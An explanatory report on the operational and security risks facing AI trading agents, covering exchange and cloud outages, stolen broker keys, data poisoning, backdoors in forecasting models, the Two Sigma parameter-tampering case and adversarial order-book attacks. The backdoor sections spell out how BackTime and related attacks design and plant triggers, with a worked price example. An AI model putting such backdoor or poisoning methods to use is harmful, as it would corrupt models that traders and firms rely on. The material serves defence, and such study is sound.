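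CyrusOne first told its clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on November 27, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME halted its futures and options markets more than 16 hours later, at about 8:40 p.m. Its currency platform, EBS, followed about an hour later. At 9:32 p.m., CME was still telling customers that it expected a fix "in the near term", according to The DESK's *CME markets down as data centre overheats*.

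CME had a backup data centre near New York but chose not to use it, because the information it had pointed to a short outage. The halt lasted more than ten hours and stopped trading in contracts on oil, gold, US interest rates and much else. Malaysia's exchange, which runs its derivatives trading on CME's system, could not reopen that day but could still settle existing contracts, according to a statement published by Markets Media. Interactive Brokers noted that brokers without live quotes suspended contracts or used their own price estimates. An agent that traded a related product, such as a gold fund, may therefore have kept trading without one of its main price references.

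The backup was in a different city and apparently working, so the weak point was the decision to wait. A rule set in advance can limit the damage from misjudging how long a fault will last. Suppose moving to the backup takes two hours. Waiting is better if the fault lasts 30 minutes, but moving at once is better if it lasts ten hours. Since nobody knows how long the fault will last, an exchange could wait for as long as the move would take, then start moving. In this example the halt would last at most four hours, and never more than twice as long as with perfect foresight.

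This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of moving to the backup. High-frequency traders keep their computers in or near the Aurora building, and every customer's connection to the backup has to work. CME also changed how it handles long-standing orders during a move, effective November 23, according to a CME Group notice (2025). The cooling failed four days later, though there is no public evidence that the change affected the decision.

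CME had two more major outages on January 27 and February 25, 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME's Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). The February fault stopped trading in natural gas contracts for 35 minutes and in metals for an hour and a half, according to the times in Reuters' *CME Group halts metals and natural gas trading on technical issues*. CME cancelled all orders that were due to expire that day or on a set date, but kept acknowledged orders that had no expiry date. An agent that assumed CME had kept all its orders could have lost a stop-loss without noticing, while one that assumed they had all been cancelled could have placed the same order twice.

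### Cloud failures at Robinhood and Coinbase

Many brokers and crypto exchanges rent their computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On October 20, 2025, a fault at AWS's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, took down both Robinhood and the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet* (Weiss, 2025). Someone who had opened an account at each as a precaution could have lost access to both.

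The fault began in software meant to prevent outages. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, three copies of a program, each in a separate location, kept the internet address of a widely used database up to date. One copy was unusually slow and was still applying an old list of addresses when a second copy finished applying a newer one. The slow copy overwrote the new list with the old one. The second copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address, and none of the three copies could repair it. The separate locations protected against a fire or a power cut, but not against a flaw in the software the copies shared.

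Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but the effects on other services lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Automatic safeguards caused some of these effects. One system wrongly classified healthy equipment as failed and took it out of service, until engineers switched off its automatic failover.

Some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel, even for data centres outside Virginia, because sign-in depended on systems in Virginia. A broker with a backup system elsewhere could therefore have been unable to manage it, even though it was running. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate customers because a system that checked their accounts was returning wrong answers. The designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but had not considered that it might respond incorrectly.

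On May 7, 2026, several chillers failed in a single AWS building in Virginia, and Coinbase stopped nearly all trading for about eight hours. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) gives two main reasons for the length of the outage.

First, Coinbase ran its matching engine on a group of five computers in one building. At least three of the five must agree on each order, so the group can survive the loss of any two, but the overheating took out three. Splitting the computers two, two and one between three buildings would have kept at least three running if any one building failed. However, every order would then have had to wait for a reply from another building, which Coinbase considers too slow for a serious market. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail* accepts that argument for normal trading, but criticises Coinbase for having no prepared way to move the engine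 when its building failed. Engineers had to change the code during the outage because the engine would not start unless it could find all five computers.

The second reason was that a defect stopped a messaging service managed by AWS from automatically shifting work away from the failed machines. Coinbase's fee calculator then stopped, and without fees the company could not quote prices. The matching engine regained its majority at 12:06 a.m. Eastern time, but full trading did not resume until 3:49 a.m. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) notes that either problem alone would have been manageable.

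Coinbase reopened its markets in stages. From 2:25 a.m. customers could cancel orders but not place new ones, and an auction phase followed before full trading resumed. An agent needs to recognise the cancel-only stage, or it might cancel its stop-loss to replace it and then be unable to place the new one.

### The ransomware attack on ION

The ION attack disrupted the work brokers do after a trade. ION sells software that processes trades in derivatives such as futures and options. On January 31, 2023, it had to shut down access to some services after hackers seized control of its servers, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. The outage affected 42 clients, including about a fifth of the 67 firms that belonged to CME's clearing house. Some of the 42 had to process trades by hand.

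Insurance Journal (2023) reports that investigators attributed the attack on ION to LockBit, a Russian ransomware gang. According to American Banker's *Ransomware attack on ION Trading shows markets' vulnerability to hackers*, ION's systems came back the following week, after the attacker said the company had paid a ransom.

A spare data centre would have done little to help a client, since both sites would have needed ION's software. A client also could not easily have installed a competitor's product in the middle of a working week. The practical backup was staff with spreadsheets, who are slow and make mistakes but do not depend on the same servers.

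The attack also delayed a weekly report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The report shows the positions that different kinds of traders hold. It relies on data from brokers, and was still behind schedule more than a month after the attack. An agent that used the report as an input would have been working with old figures, even if its owner had no direct dealings with ION.

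### How a shared cause defeats a backup

Suppose a main system and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage of a login service they both use. Both are then down at once slightly more than 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Making each system more reliable in other ways would barely change that figure.

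The shared cause may be a building, a supplier, a login service, a software update sent to both systems at once, or a service that carries traffic to both. A broker that rents from two cloud companies but puts both behind Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, still has a single point of failure. In 2025 a three-hour fault at Cloudflare affected several brokers' sites, according to Finance Magnates' *Coinbase Restores Trading After a Six-Hour AWS-Related Outage*.

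Updates are the easiest of these to separate. A firm can install a new version on one system and run it for a few days before updating the other. However, this leaves the second system without security fixes for longer.

### Knight Capital, where one firm did the damage

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares in 2012. That summer its staff installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a different function, and the eighth server still had that function's code. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the old code processed 212 customer orders on the morning of August 1. It kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders, and in about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

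Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began running the old code too. A firm can cause its own common-mode failure by rolling every system back to the same faulty version.

No other firm used Knight's software. The exchanges and data feeds carried out and reported Knight's orders correctly, and other traders felt the effects only through prices. Differences between firms' software confined the damage to Knight's own accounts and the shares it traded, but could not protect Knight itself. A similar but much milder case occurred on July 14, 2026, when a change to Coinbase's own settings interrupted trading for 50 minutes, according to The Block's *Coinbase says 'low-risk' config change behind 50-minute July 14 outage*.

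The two kinds of failure also create different incentives. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake and soon had to sell itself to a competitor. CME, in its annual report, described the effect of the November halt on its own business as "limited and not material". Most of the cost fell on customers, who had few other places to trade. A supplier in that position has less reason to pay for a better backup than its customers would like.

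### What a broker key allows

An agent usually proves its identity with a key that the owner copies into its settings, or a token that the broker issues after the owner signs in. Anyone who steals the key or token can do whatever it permits. Permissions fall into three broad groups: reading balances and past orders, trading, and moving money out of the account.

An agent almost never needs to withdraw money, so its key should not allow withdrawals. But someone who steals the key can still take money by trading. Suppose the thief owns 600 shares of a thinly traded company, worth $10 each, and offers them for sale at $15. The thief then uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them. The victim pays $9,000 for shares worth $6,000, and the thief gains $3,000. Either a list of shares that the agent may trade or a rule against paying far above the recent price would block this, provided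 that the broker or a separate program enforces it.

Customers who use different exchanges and strategies still share a risk if one service holds their API keys, because a thief needs to break into only that company. In December 2022, 3Commas, whose trading bots connect to customers' crypto exchange accounts, confirmed that a leaked set of its customers' keys was genuine.

Giving each program its own credentials limits the damage if one key is stolen. The program that collects data needs a key that can only read, while the trading program needs one that can trade in a single account. Many platforms also let the owner restrict a key to certain internet addresses, so that a thief cannot use it from elsewhere. Read access should also be limited, because agents connected to Robinhood can see a lot.

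### Keeping control during an outage

The owner also needs a way to cancel orders that does not depend on the agent. This could be a small program on another machine, with its own key and internet connection, or the broker's telephone desk. If the backup uses the same cloud provider or login service as the agent, both may fail together. Revoking the agent's key is not a substitute, because orders already in the market may stay there.

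A lost reply can also cause an agent to place the same order twice. Suppose an agent sends an order to sell 600 shares and the connection drops before the broker answers. If the order went through and the agent sends it again, the agent tries to sell 1,200 shares in total. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number and reuse that number when retrying, so that the broker can reject the duplicate. After any outage, the agent should ask the broker for its current positions and open orders and correct its own records before trading again.

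These measures aren't reliable until someone has practised them. CME Group's *Operational Resilience* invites customers to join annual industry exercises, and Coinbase now plans regular failover drills on its live systems. A private trader can run a simpler test with a very small position by disconnecting the agent, cancelling its orders by the other route, restarting it and checking that its records match the broker's. Repeating the test without the broker's app is also useful, since a fault at the broker may stop both the app and the agent.

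### Who supervises the shared suppliers

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks, brokers and exchanges, and left those firms to manage their suppliers. The European Union went further with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their own systems and plan how they would leave a critical supplier. EU authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They can inspect the supplier, issue recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

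The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg. It included neither ION nor any company whose main business is developing AI models. DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover a rented language model, so the authorities could add an AI developer to the list. Until they do, a firm that rents a model directly from its developer may be relying on an unsupervised supplier, even if a supervised cloud company offers the same model.

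The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect in January 2025. Regulators can set standards for a supplier, including an AI company, require it to report incidents and investigate it, but only after the Treasury has designated it. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and that month Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

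The main US rule for securities markets, Regulation SCI, covers exchanges, clearing houses, the consolidated price feeds and some large private trading venues. They must have backup sites well away from their main ones, and plans to resume trading by the next business day, or within two hours for the most critical systems. The rule applies to cloud companies only indirectly, because an exchange remains responsible for systems that someone else runs for it. It does not give the SEC direct oversight of AI model suppliers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The CFTC regulates CME's futures markets under separate rules.

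These regimes focus on keeping services running, and they apply to financial firms and their suppliers. A private trader who connects a language model to a brokerage account has no duty to keep a register or plan an exit, and no regulator checks whether thousands of such traders have chosen the same model.

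## Data poisoning and tampering with model parameters

A poisoned model can keep making bad trades for months after the attacker has gone, even if all of its suppliers are working normally. This makes poisoning different from an outage, which ends when engineers restore the service.

Data poisoning differs from adversarial evasion in that its effects persist after the attacker stops. Suppose a false headline makes a trading agent sell its shares. If the agent decides correctly once the headline is gone, the attack was evasion. If the agent saved a note that the company's managers are dishonest, and the note makes it sell again a month later, the attacker has poisoned its memory.

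### What the attacker leaves behind

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What persists | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | The "right answers" in training examples | Weights learned from them | Retraining on clean data |
| Altered inputs | Prices, volumes or text in training examples | Weights learned from them | Retraining on clean data |
| Backdoor | Training examples, so that a chosen pattern predicts a chosen outcome | A hidden link in the weights | Retraining on clean data |
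| Poisoned memory | Notes that an agent saves and reads again | The false note | Deleting it, and any notes based on it |
| Parameter tampering | Numbers in a finished model or its settings | The changed numbers | Restoring a trusted version |

Altering a small share of training labels can do a lot of damage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment by Gallagher and colleagues (2022) on neural networks that forecast share prices and futures returns. The attackers calculated how profitable each training example would have been, used the results to choose 10% of the examples, and swapped their "buy" and "sell" labels. Losses rose by more than 130% after retraining. This attack usually requires access to the system owner's files, because owners usually calculate such labels from prices with their own code.

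Altered inputs are easily mistaken for poisoning even when their effects don't persist. In a 2016 study by Alfeld and colleagues, small edits to recent natural-gas prices produced false spikes and dips in a forecast. Zeng and colleagues classify this as poisoning, but by the test above it was adversarial evasion, because the forecasting model was fixed and its next forecast from correct prices would have been normal. Altering a price history so that buying every Monday looks profitable is poisoning, because the resulting strategy persists after the prices are corrected.

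A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the *trigger*. The model works normally the rest of the time, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can poison a language-model trader's memory without training the model if the trader reuses its notes without checking them, as four of the seven designs that Wang and Saxena audited do. Because the model's weights stay the same, the damage is easy to repair once someone finds the false note. Finding it may be hard if the agent has since written ten other notes that rely on it.

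### How BackTime plants a backdoor

Most early research on backdoors concerned models that classify things, such as pictures of road signs. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended backdoors to models that forecast several related series of numbers at once. The paper used traffic, weather and electricity data, but the method is easier to follow with a share price.

Suppose the last genuine price is $10.00. The attacker overwrites the next four prices in the training data with a small wiggle, which is the trigger, and the seven after that with a rise and fall, which is the *target pattern*:

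trigger: $10.01, $9.99, $10.02, $9.98

target pattern: $10.10, $10.20, $10.30, $10.40, $10.30, $10.20, $10.10

The attacker repeats this at many points in the history, each time adding the changes to the last genuine price. A model trained on the altered history learns that the wiggle comes before a rise. Later, the attacker buys shares, makes the wiggle appear in the live data, and sells to the agents that expect the price to rise.

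BackTime automatically chooses where to put the triggers and what they look like. It first trains an ordinary forecasting model and finds the moments that model predicts worst, because Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor is easiest to plant there. A small neural network then generates a trigger for each moment, using the recent values and how the series move together. A cap keeps the trigger small, and a penalty encourages its ups and downs to cancel out, as they do in the example, so that it resembles ordinary noise.

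To improve the triggers, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's model on the poisoned data. The attacker then measures the gap between the stand-in's forecast and the target pattern, adjusts the trigger designer to narrow that gap, and repeats the process. In symbols, the attacker chooses the trigger *g* that minimises

error( f(history containing *g*; θ\*), target pattern )

where *f* is the forecasting model and θ\* is the set of weights that training on the poisoned data produces. Changing *g* also changes the data and therefore θ\*, which is why the attacker has to alternate between the two steps. The victim's model doesn't have to match the stand-in. In one set of tests the stand-in was a design called FEDformer and the victim used another, TimesNet.

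Lin and colleagues planted triggers at 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. Each trigger and pattern together overwrite 11 steps, so if none overlapped, the attack altered about a third of the time steps in the chosen series, or roughly a tenth of all the numbers in the dataset. The attack still worked with half as many triggers.

On PEMS03, one of the traffic datasets, the average gap between the poisoned models' forecasts and the attacker's pattern was 17.5 when the trigger was present, compared with 35.6 for models trained on clean data. The poisoned models' error on ordinary traffic was 18.2, so they forecast the attacker's pattern about as accurately as real traffic. Clean models did only slightly better on ordinary traffic, with an error of 17.3. A randomly generated trigger still reduced the gap to 22.0, so much of the effect did not require a carefully designed trigger.

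### Longer forecasts and delayed patterns

BackTime targeted forecasts of 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors to forecasts of up to 720 steps, but assumed a more powerful attacker, who controls the outside company to which the owner sends the data for training. This attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data, and can give the few poisoned examples extra weight.

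BadTime also spreads its trigger across series that help predict the target. An owner who distrusts a forecast for one share would look first at that share's recent prices and might find only part of the trigger there.

One of the seven datasets contained daily exchange rates for eight currencies against the dollar. On this dataset, the average gap between the forecast and the labels containing the attacker's pattern was 0.20 for backdoored models and 0.55 for clean models, across six model designs. These errors are on a different scale from those in the BackTime study. The pattern covered the first 52 days of a 96-day forecast. Over all seven datasets, the average gap was 0.29 for BadTime and 0.67 for BackTime, although BackTime was not designed for such long forecasts. BadTime raised the models' ordinary error by less than 1% on average. Xiang and colleagues normally poisoned 10% of the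 training examples, but the attack remained effective at 1%.

A third attack, from January 2026, lets the attacker choose when the false pattern starts in each series. In BackTime, the pattern has to start immediately after the trigger, at the same moment in every series. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, encoded a delay in the trigger, so the forecast for one share could go wrong at once and the forecast for another a few steps later. They suggest an attacker could make a model predict a price rise several days ahead. Their forecasts covered only 12 steps and the pattern took up seven, so the longest delay was five steps.

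They poisoned the same shares of time steps and series as Lin and colleagues. On weather data, the better of their two versions reduced the gap from the attacker's pattern to 3.5, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. However, it also raised the models' ordinary error to 15.6, compared with 10.7 for BackTime, which an owner might notice. On PEMS03 the improvement was small. The new attack's best average gap was 17.2, compared with 18.6 for a much simpler method that copies the values preceding similar patterns in the real data.

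All three studies tried to find the tampering with anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data looks like and flag departures from it. On the usual scoring scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most scores were between 0.45 and 0.65. But in Xiang and colleagues' own tests, a detector scored 0.80 against BackTime on one electricity dataset, so how well detectors can find the attack depends partly on the data.

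### Whether trading alone could plant a backdoor

The attackers in these studies edit a dataset or control the training. Anyone can add to the price history of a public market by trading in it, but planting a backdoor that way would be expensive, because the attacker would have to make the real price follow both the trigger and the target pattern repeatedly.

A year of US share trading has about 98,000 minutes, so planting triggers at 3% of them would take nearly 3,000 attempts. In the small company's order book from the first section, someone who buys 600 shares and immediately sells them again pays $6,027, receives $5,982 and loses $45 before commission. If each attempt took only one such round trip, a year of them would cost about $133,000. The attack would probably cost much more, because the attacker has to keep the price on a set path for 11 minutes while other people trade. It would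 also be market manipulation, and the exchange would have thousands of instances on record.

Setting off an existing backdoor is much cheaper, because it takes only one trigger lasting a few time steps. An attacker who had already altered a popular free dataset could do this with a few trades in a thinly traded share. Every model trained on that dataset might then make the same false forecast at the same time, which would be a common-mode failure. None of the three studies tested a trigger made of real trades, and other traders' orders could easily distort its shape.

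Models that retrain every night on the latest market data may be easier to poison through trading, because the attacker can add a little bad data each time. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who added a few malicious examples to each round of retraining. The model misclassified 0.73% of cases after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. An owner who checked the error rate after round ten would have seen little to worry about. The data was synthetic and had only two dimensions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many rounds an attack on a real trading model would take.

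### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

In the best-documented case of tampering with trading models, an insider at Two Sigma changed model parameters without poisoning any data. Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses models to forecast prices and trades on the forecasts. It kept the models' parameters in a database that many employees could edit.

Two Sigma employees had recognised by March 2019 that some of the firm's models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm waited until August 2023 to address them, according to an SEC press release carried by Mondo Visione. In between, one employee made unauthorised changes to 14 models, which led the firm to make investment decisions for clients that it otherwise would not have made. The SEC faulted Two Sigma for having no written policies for addressing the weaknesses and for failing to supervise the employee. Two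 Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle the case.

In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu secretly changed the parameters of models after the firm had approved them. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform, and received about $23 million in inflated pay as a result. They described Wu as a fugitive at the time.

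In a separate civil complaint, the SEC alleges that the changes made Wu's models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that Wu presented them as original. In a court filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Wu called the firm's controls inadequate and blamed a dispute between its two founders.

Copying even a good forecast can be harmful because it makes the firm rely on that forecast more than it intended. Suppose a firm averages ten forecasts, each with a weight of 10%. If one model copies another without the firm's knowledge, the copied forecast has a weight of 20%, and the firm has only nine independent forecasts. A $1 error in the copied forecast then shifts the average by 20 cents instead of 10.

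The copying may also have exposed the scheme. Stempel reported for Reuters that, according to authorities, employees noticed in 2023 that Wu's models were more correlated with others than they expected. Owners who measure the correlation between their models to check for diversity can therefore use the same figures to look for tampering.

Like poisoning, an insider's edit continues to have effects after the person has left. But the model did not learn from corrupted data, so cleaning the data or changing the training method would not have helped. *Parameter tampering* is a more useful name because it suggests the right defences, which are restricting who can change the parameters, recording every change and being able to undo it. The alleged use of misleading test data is a separate problem, since it would affect which models the firm approves but would not change the models themselves.

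The case also shows that someone can profit from tampering without betting against the victim. If the allegations are true, the money came from a bonus, so a search for suspicious market trades would have found nothing.

### Checking data and parameters before use

Comparing hashes takes little effort and helps protect a model's parameters against unnoticed changes. When reviewers approve a model, the firm records a hash of its parameters. Before each trading day, a separate program recalculates the hash and blocks the model if the two differ. This would catch a change made after approval, as long as the person who can edit the parameters cannot also edit the recorded hash.

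A hash can't show whether the data or the model was sound when the hash was recorded. If a dataset already contained BackTime's triggers at that point, the poisoned version would pass the check. A digital signature has the same limit, since an insider with the right to sign can sign a bad file. When a model retrains every night, its parameters are supposed to change, so the firm has to approve and protect the training code, the settings and each day's data.

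Requiring a second person to approve every change makes it harder for one employee to act alone. But the reviewer needs independent evidence, because even a careful reviewer may approve a bad model if its author chose the test data. It is safer for someone else to run the tests, on data the author has not seen and cannot alter.

Several companies sell the same price history, so the owner of a trading system can buy it from two of them and compare every price. If one history shows $10.40 for a certain minute and the other shows $10.02, at least one is wrong, even if each looks plausible on its own. This comparison could expose small edits that an anomaly detector would miss.

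As with live feeds, the comparison fails if both vendors resell the same source. It also cannot reveal a pattern that someone created with real trades, since both vendors would record those trades correctly. Harmless differences cause false alarms. For instance, after a company splits each share into two, one vendor may halve all the earlier prices while the other leaves them unchanged. The comparison is impossible for data that has only one seller, such as a firm's own investor-sentiment score.

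### Training on data that may be poisoned

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 older defences against backdoors in forecasting models in *TIMEGUARD* and found that most did very little. Defences that throw out suspicious training examples judge each example as a whole, but a backdoor may affect only a few of the time series in an example, and the clean series make it hard to detect. Other defences look for examples that a model learns unusually quickly, but a forecasting model soon learns clean and poisoned examples about equally well.

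TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues published in May 2026, judges each series separately. It starts with a small set of examples that pass two tests:

1. An extra model tries to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker taught the data that the trigger leads to the pattern, but not the reverse, so poisoned examples tend to be harder to reconstruct backwards.
2. TimeGuard compares each example with its closest matches. Poisoned examples tend to resemble one another unusually closely, because a backdoor works best when the model sees many similar triggers.

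The method trains on the examples that pass both tests, then gradually adds others that are easy to predict and not too similar to those still treated as suspect. It never uses more than half of the examples for any series at one time.

The table shows results for BackTime on the PEMS03 traffic data, averaged over three model designs. A good defence keeps the ordinary error low and moves the forecast away from the attacker's pattern.

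| Defence | Ordinary error | Gap from attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering suspicious examples (Spectral) | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Reconstructing the trigger to remove its effect (IMS) | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Further training on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Planting a protective backdoor (PDB) | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

TimeGuard did by far the best here and, unlike further training or PDB, did not need data already known to be clean. It made training take 58% longer. Nguyen and colleagues also built an attack specifically to evade TimeGuard. This attack reduced the gap from 39.3 to 30.6, still about twice the gap for the same attack with no defence.

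The results were weaker on the ETTm1 electricity dataset. The gap was 1.44 with TimeGuard and 1.42 with PDB, compared with 0.81 with no defence. TimeGuard also raised the ordinary error by about 14%. A large gap shows only that the forecast no longer follows the attacker's pattern, so it may still be wrong.

TimeGuard's main tests used traffic, weather and electricity data, and markets may be harder. It favours examples that are easy to predict, so it could leave out crashes, which are rare and hard to predict, even though a trading model needs to learn from them. An owner who tries TimeGuard should check which days it discards.

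TimeGuard also protects only owners who control the training. In the BadTime scenario, the attacker runs the training and could leave the defence out.

An owner who receives a finished model can test it for a backdoor, but the tests are weak. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three methods that look for triggers in live inputs. The best scored 0.55 on average, barely better than guessing, and took 11 to 15 times as long as making the forecast alone. That delay would rule it out for many fast strategies even if it detected triggers reliably.

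### Checking an agent's memory

Ordinary code can check some memories before an agent saves them. If a note records that the agent sold 600 shares at $9.97 on Tuesday, the code can compare it with the broker's records and reject it if they don't match. This would stop an attacker from adding a fake past trade to TradingAgents' log.

The lessons an agent stores are harder to check than its trades. For example, a broker's records can't settle whether "this company's shares always recover within an hour of bad news" is true. The agent can at least record where each lesson came from, give it an expiry date, and keep text from outside sources separate from conclusions based on its own trades. If a source later proves false, the owner can find and delete every lesson that relied on it. A plausible but false lesson would still get through if nobody had yet questioned its source.

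### Repairing a poisoned model

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Xiang and colleagues tried this on BadTime with one model design and three datasets. They scored each repair from 0% (the backdoor was intact) to 100% (the model followed the attacker's pattern no more closely than a clean model does).

The repair removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor when it used 5% of the original training data, and between 86% and 95% when it used half. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to normal throughout, so the owner could not use that accuracy to tell whether the repair had worked.

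Deleting the parts of the network that are least active on clean data was even less effective, removing between 12% and 34% of the backdoor. BadTime's trigger starts out as a piece of real data, so it tends to activate the same parts of the network as ordinary inputs.

Training a new model from scratch on a clean copy of the data is more reliable. For this, an owner needs dated copies of the data, code and settings that nobody can overwrite. The copies also need to go back to before the tampering began. Prosecutors allege that the changes at Two Sigma were made between 2021 and 2023, so a firm in that position with only three months of backups might find the tampering in every one.

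Retraining can also bring the backdoor back. This happens if the attacker still has access to the dataset or if the owner downloads a fresh copy from the same corrupted source. The owner should close off the attacker's access and compare the data with another vendor's before training again. Until the new model is ready, stopping the old one from opening positions is safer than trusting that nobody will use the trigger.

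## Adversarial evasion of price-forecasting models

An attacker can make a model forecast badly by manipulating the live data it reads, even if its training data was clean and its parameters still match their recorded hash.

### How a small change can have a large effect

Let *x* be the model's input, such as the last 100 prices, and *f*(*x*) its forecast. The attacker adds a change δ, with one number for each price, and chooses it to

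maximise error( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ), with δ inside a budget

Here *y* is the right answer, or the model's own undisturbed forecast if nobody knows it yet. An attacker who wants a particular forecast, such as a sharp rise, sets *y* to that forecast and minimises the error instead. The budget keeps the change affordable or hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues, for example, limited both the share of data points an attacker could change and the size of each change.

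Suppose a model's forecast is the sum of 100 prices, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker raises every price that has a positive weight by one cent and lowers every other price by one cent. Each change raises the forecast by 0.1 cents, so together they raise it by 10 cents. Random one-cent changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the forecast by about one cent.

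Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way. An attacker without access to the model's weights cannot calculate which way to change each input, but can try many inputs and watch the output, or practise on an imitation of the model.

### When the changes are orders

An attacker who tampers with a data feed can alter any number in it, but one who can only trade has to place orders to change the model's inputs. Those orders tie up money, and other traders may fill them. Each order also stays in the book, and therefore in the model's later inputs, until someone fills it or the attacker cancels it.

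*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) studied models whose only input from the order book is the average of the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. In the small company's order book from the first section, this average is $10.004. If an attacker offers another 600 shares at $10.10, the average rises to $10.027, even though nobody has paid a higher price and more shares are now for sale.

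The data covered Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares in September and October 2019. Each model received one minute of averages and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The best model was right 37% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing.

In the first attack, the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the whole minute of data before choosing orders, which is impossible in real trading. In the second, more realistic attack, the attacker used past data and one neural network to calculate a fixed pattern of orders, then used it on later data and on other models. The table shows the results for Ford. The last column gives the share of cases the model had classified correctly in which the pattern produced the forecast the attacker wanted.

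| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random orders | Accuracy with calculated orders | Fooled by the fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Simple neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 36.1% |
| LSTM (a network designed for sequences) | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The calculated orders required an average of $10,000 to $27,000 of capital, while the random orders had a budget of more than $2 million. The models that forecast Nvidia's share price were much harder to fool. Nvidia shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so an attacker could not make such fine adjustments cheaply.

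An ordinary trader could place a fixed pattern of orders like this, but it is unclear whether it would be profitable. The attacker's assets fell by less than $1 on average, before fees. Goldblum and colleagues did not simulate trades that would profit from the false forecasts, and other traders in their simulation did not react to the attacker's orders. The models were also little more accurate than guessing, so few people would trade on them.

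*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) tested an attacker in ABIDES, a simulated market that reacts to orders. The attacker learned by trial and error to place orders that misled three reinforcement-learning traders, one of them developed by a company. It had no access to the traders' code or weights, but it could see each trader's decisions, which a public order book does not normally reveal.

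The victims lost 64–95% of their returns. Only 10–18% of those losses came from trading directly with the attacker, so most of the damage came from misleading the victims about the market. But the attacker also lost 14–43% of its portfolio.

Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attack costs the attacker less than the victim, but the two percentages they compare seem to measure different things. The victim's loss is a share of its returns, while the attacker's is a share of its whole starting budget. If so, a victim might lose $700 of the $1,000 it would have made on $100,000, while an attacker with the same budget would lose $40,000. An attacker might accept that loss to sabotage the victim, but the attack would be a poor way to make money.

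### Attacks through the data feed

Most other studies let the attacker change the victim's data directly. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020), for example, assumes that the attacker is either a hacker between a broker and its customer or a broker that is itself dishonest or hacked. The study used minute-by-minute share prices of large US companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Three neural networks used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a price would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time.

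For each share and model, the attacker used three days of data to calculate one fixed pattern of price changes, averaging about 0.02% of the price. Each share needed its own pattern, but the attacker could reuse it on later data without knowing future prices. Over the next six weeks, the models forecast a rise in more than 92% of test cases when given the altered data, although the price actually fell in half of them. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

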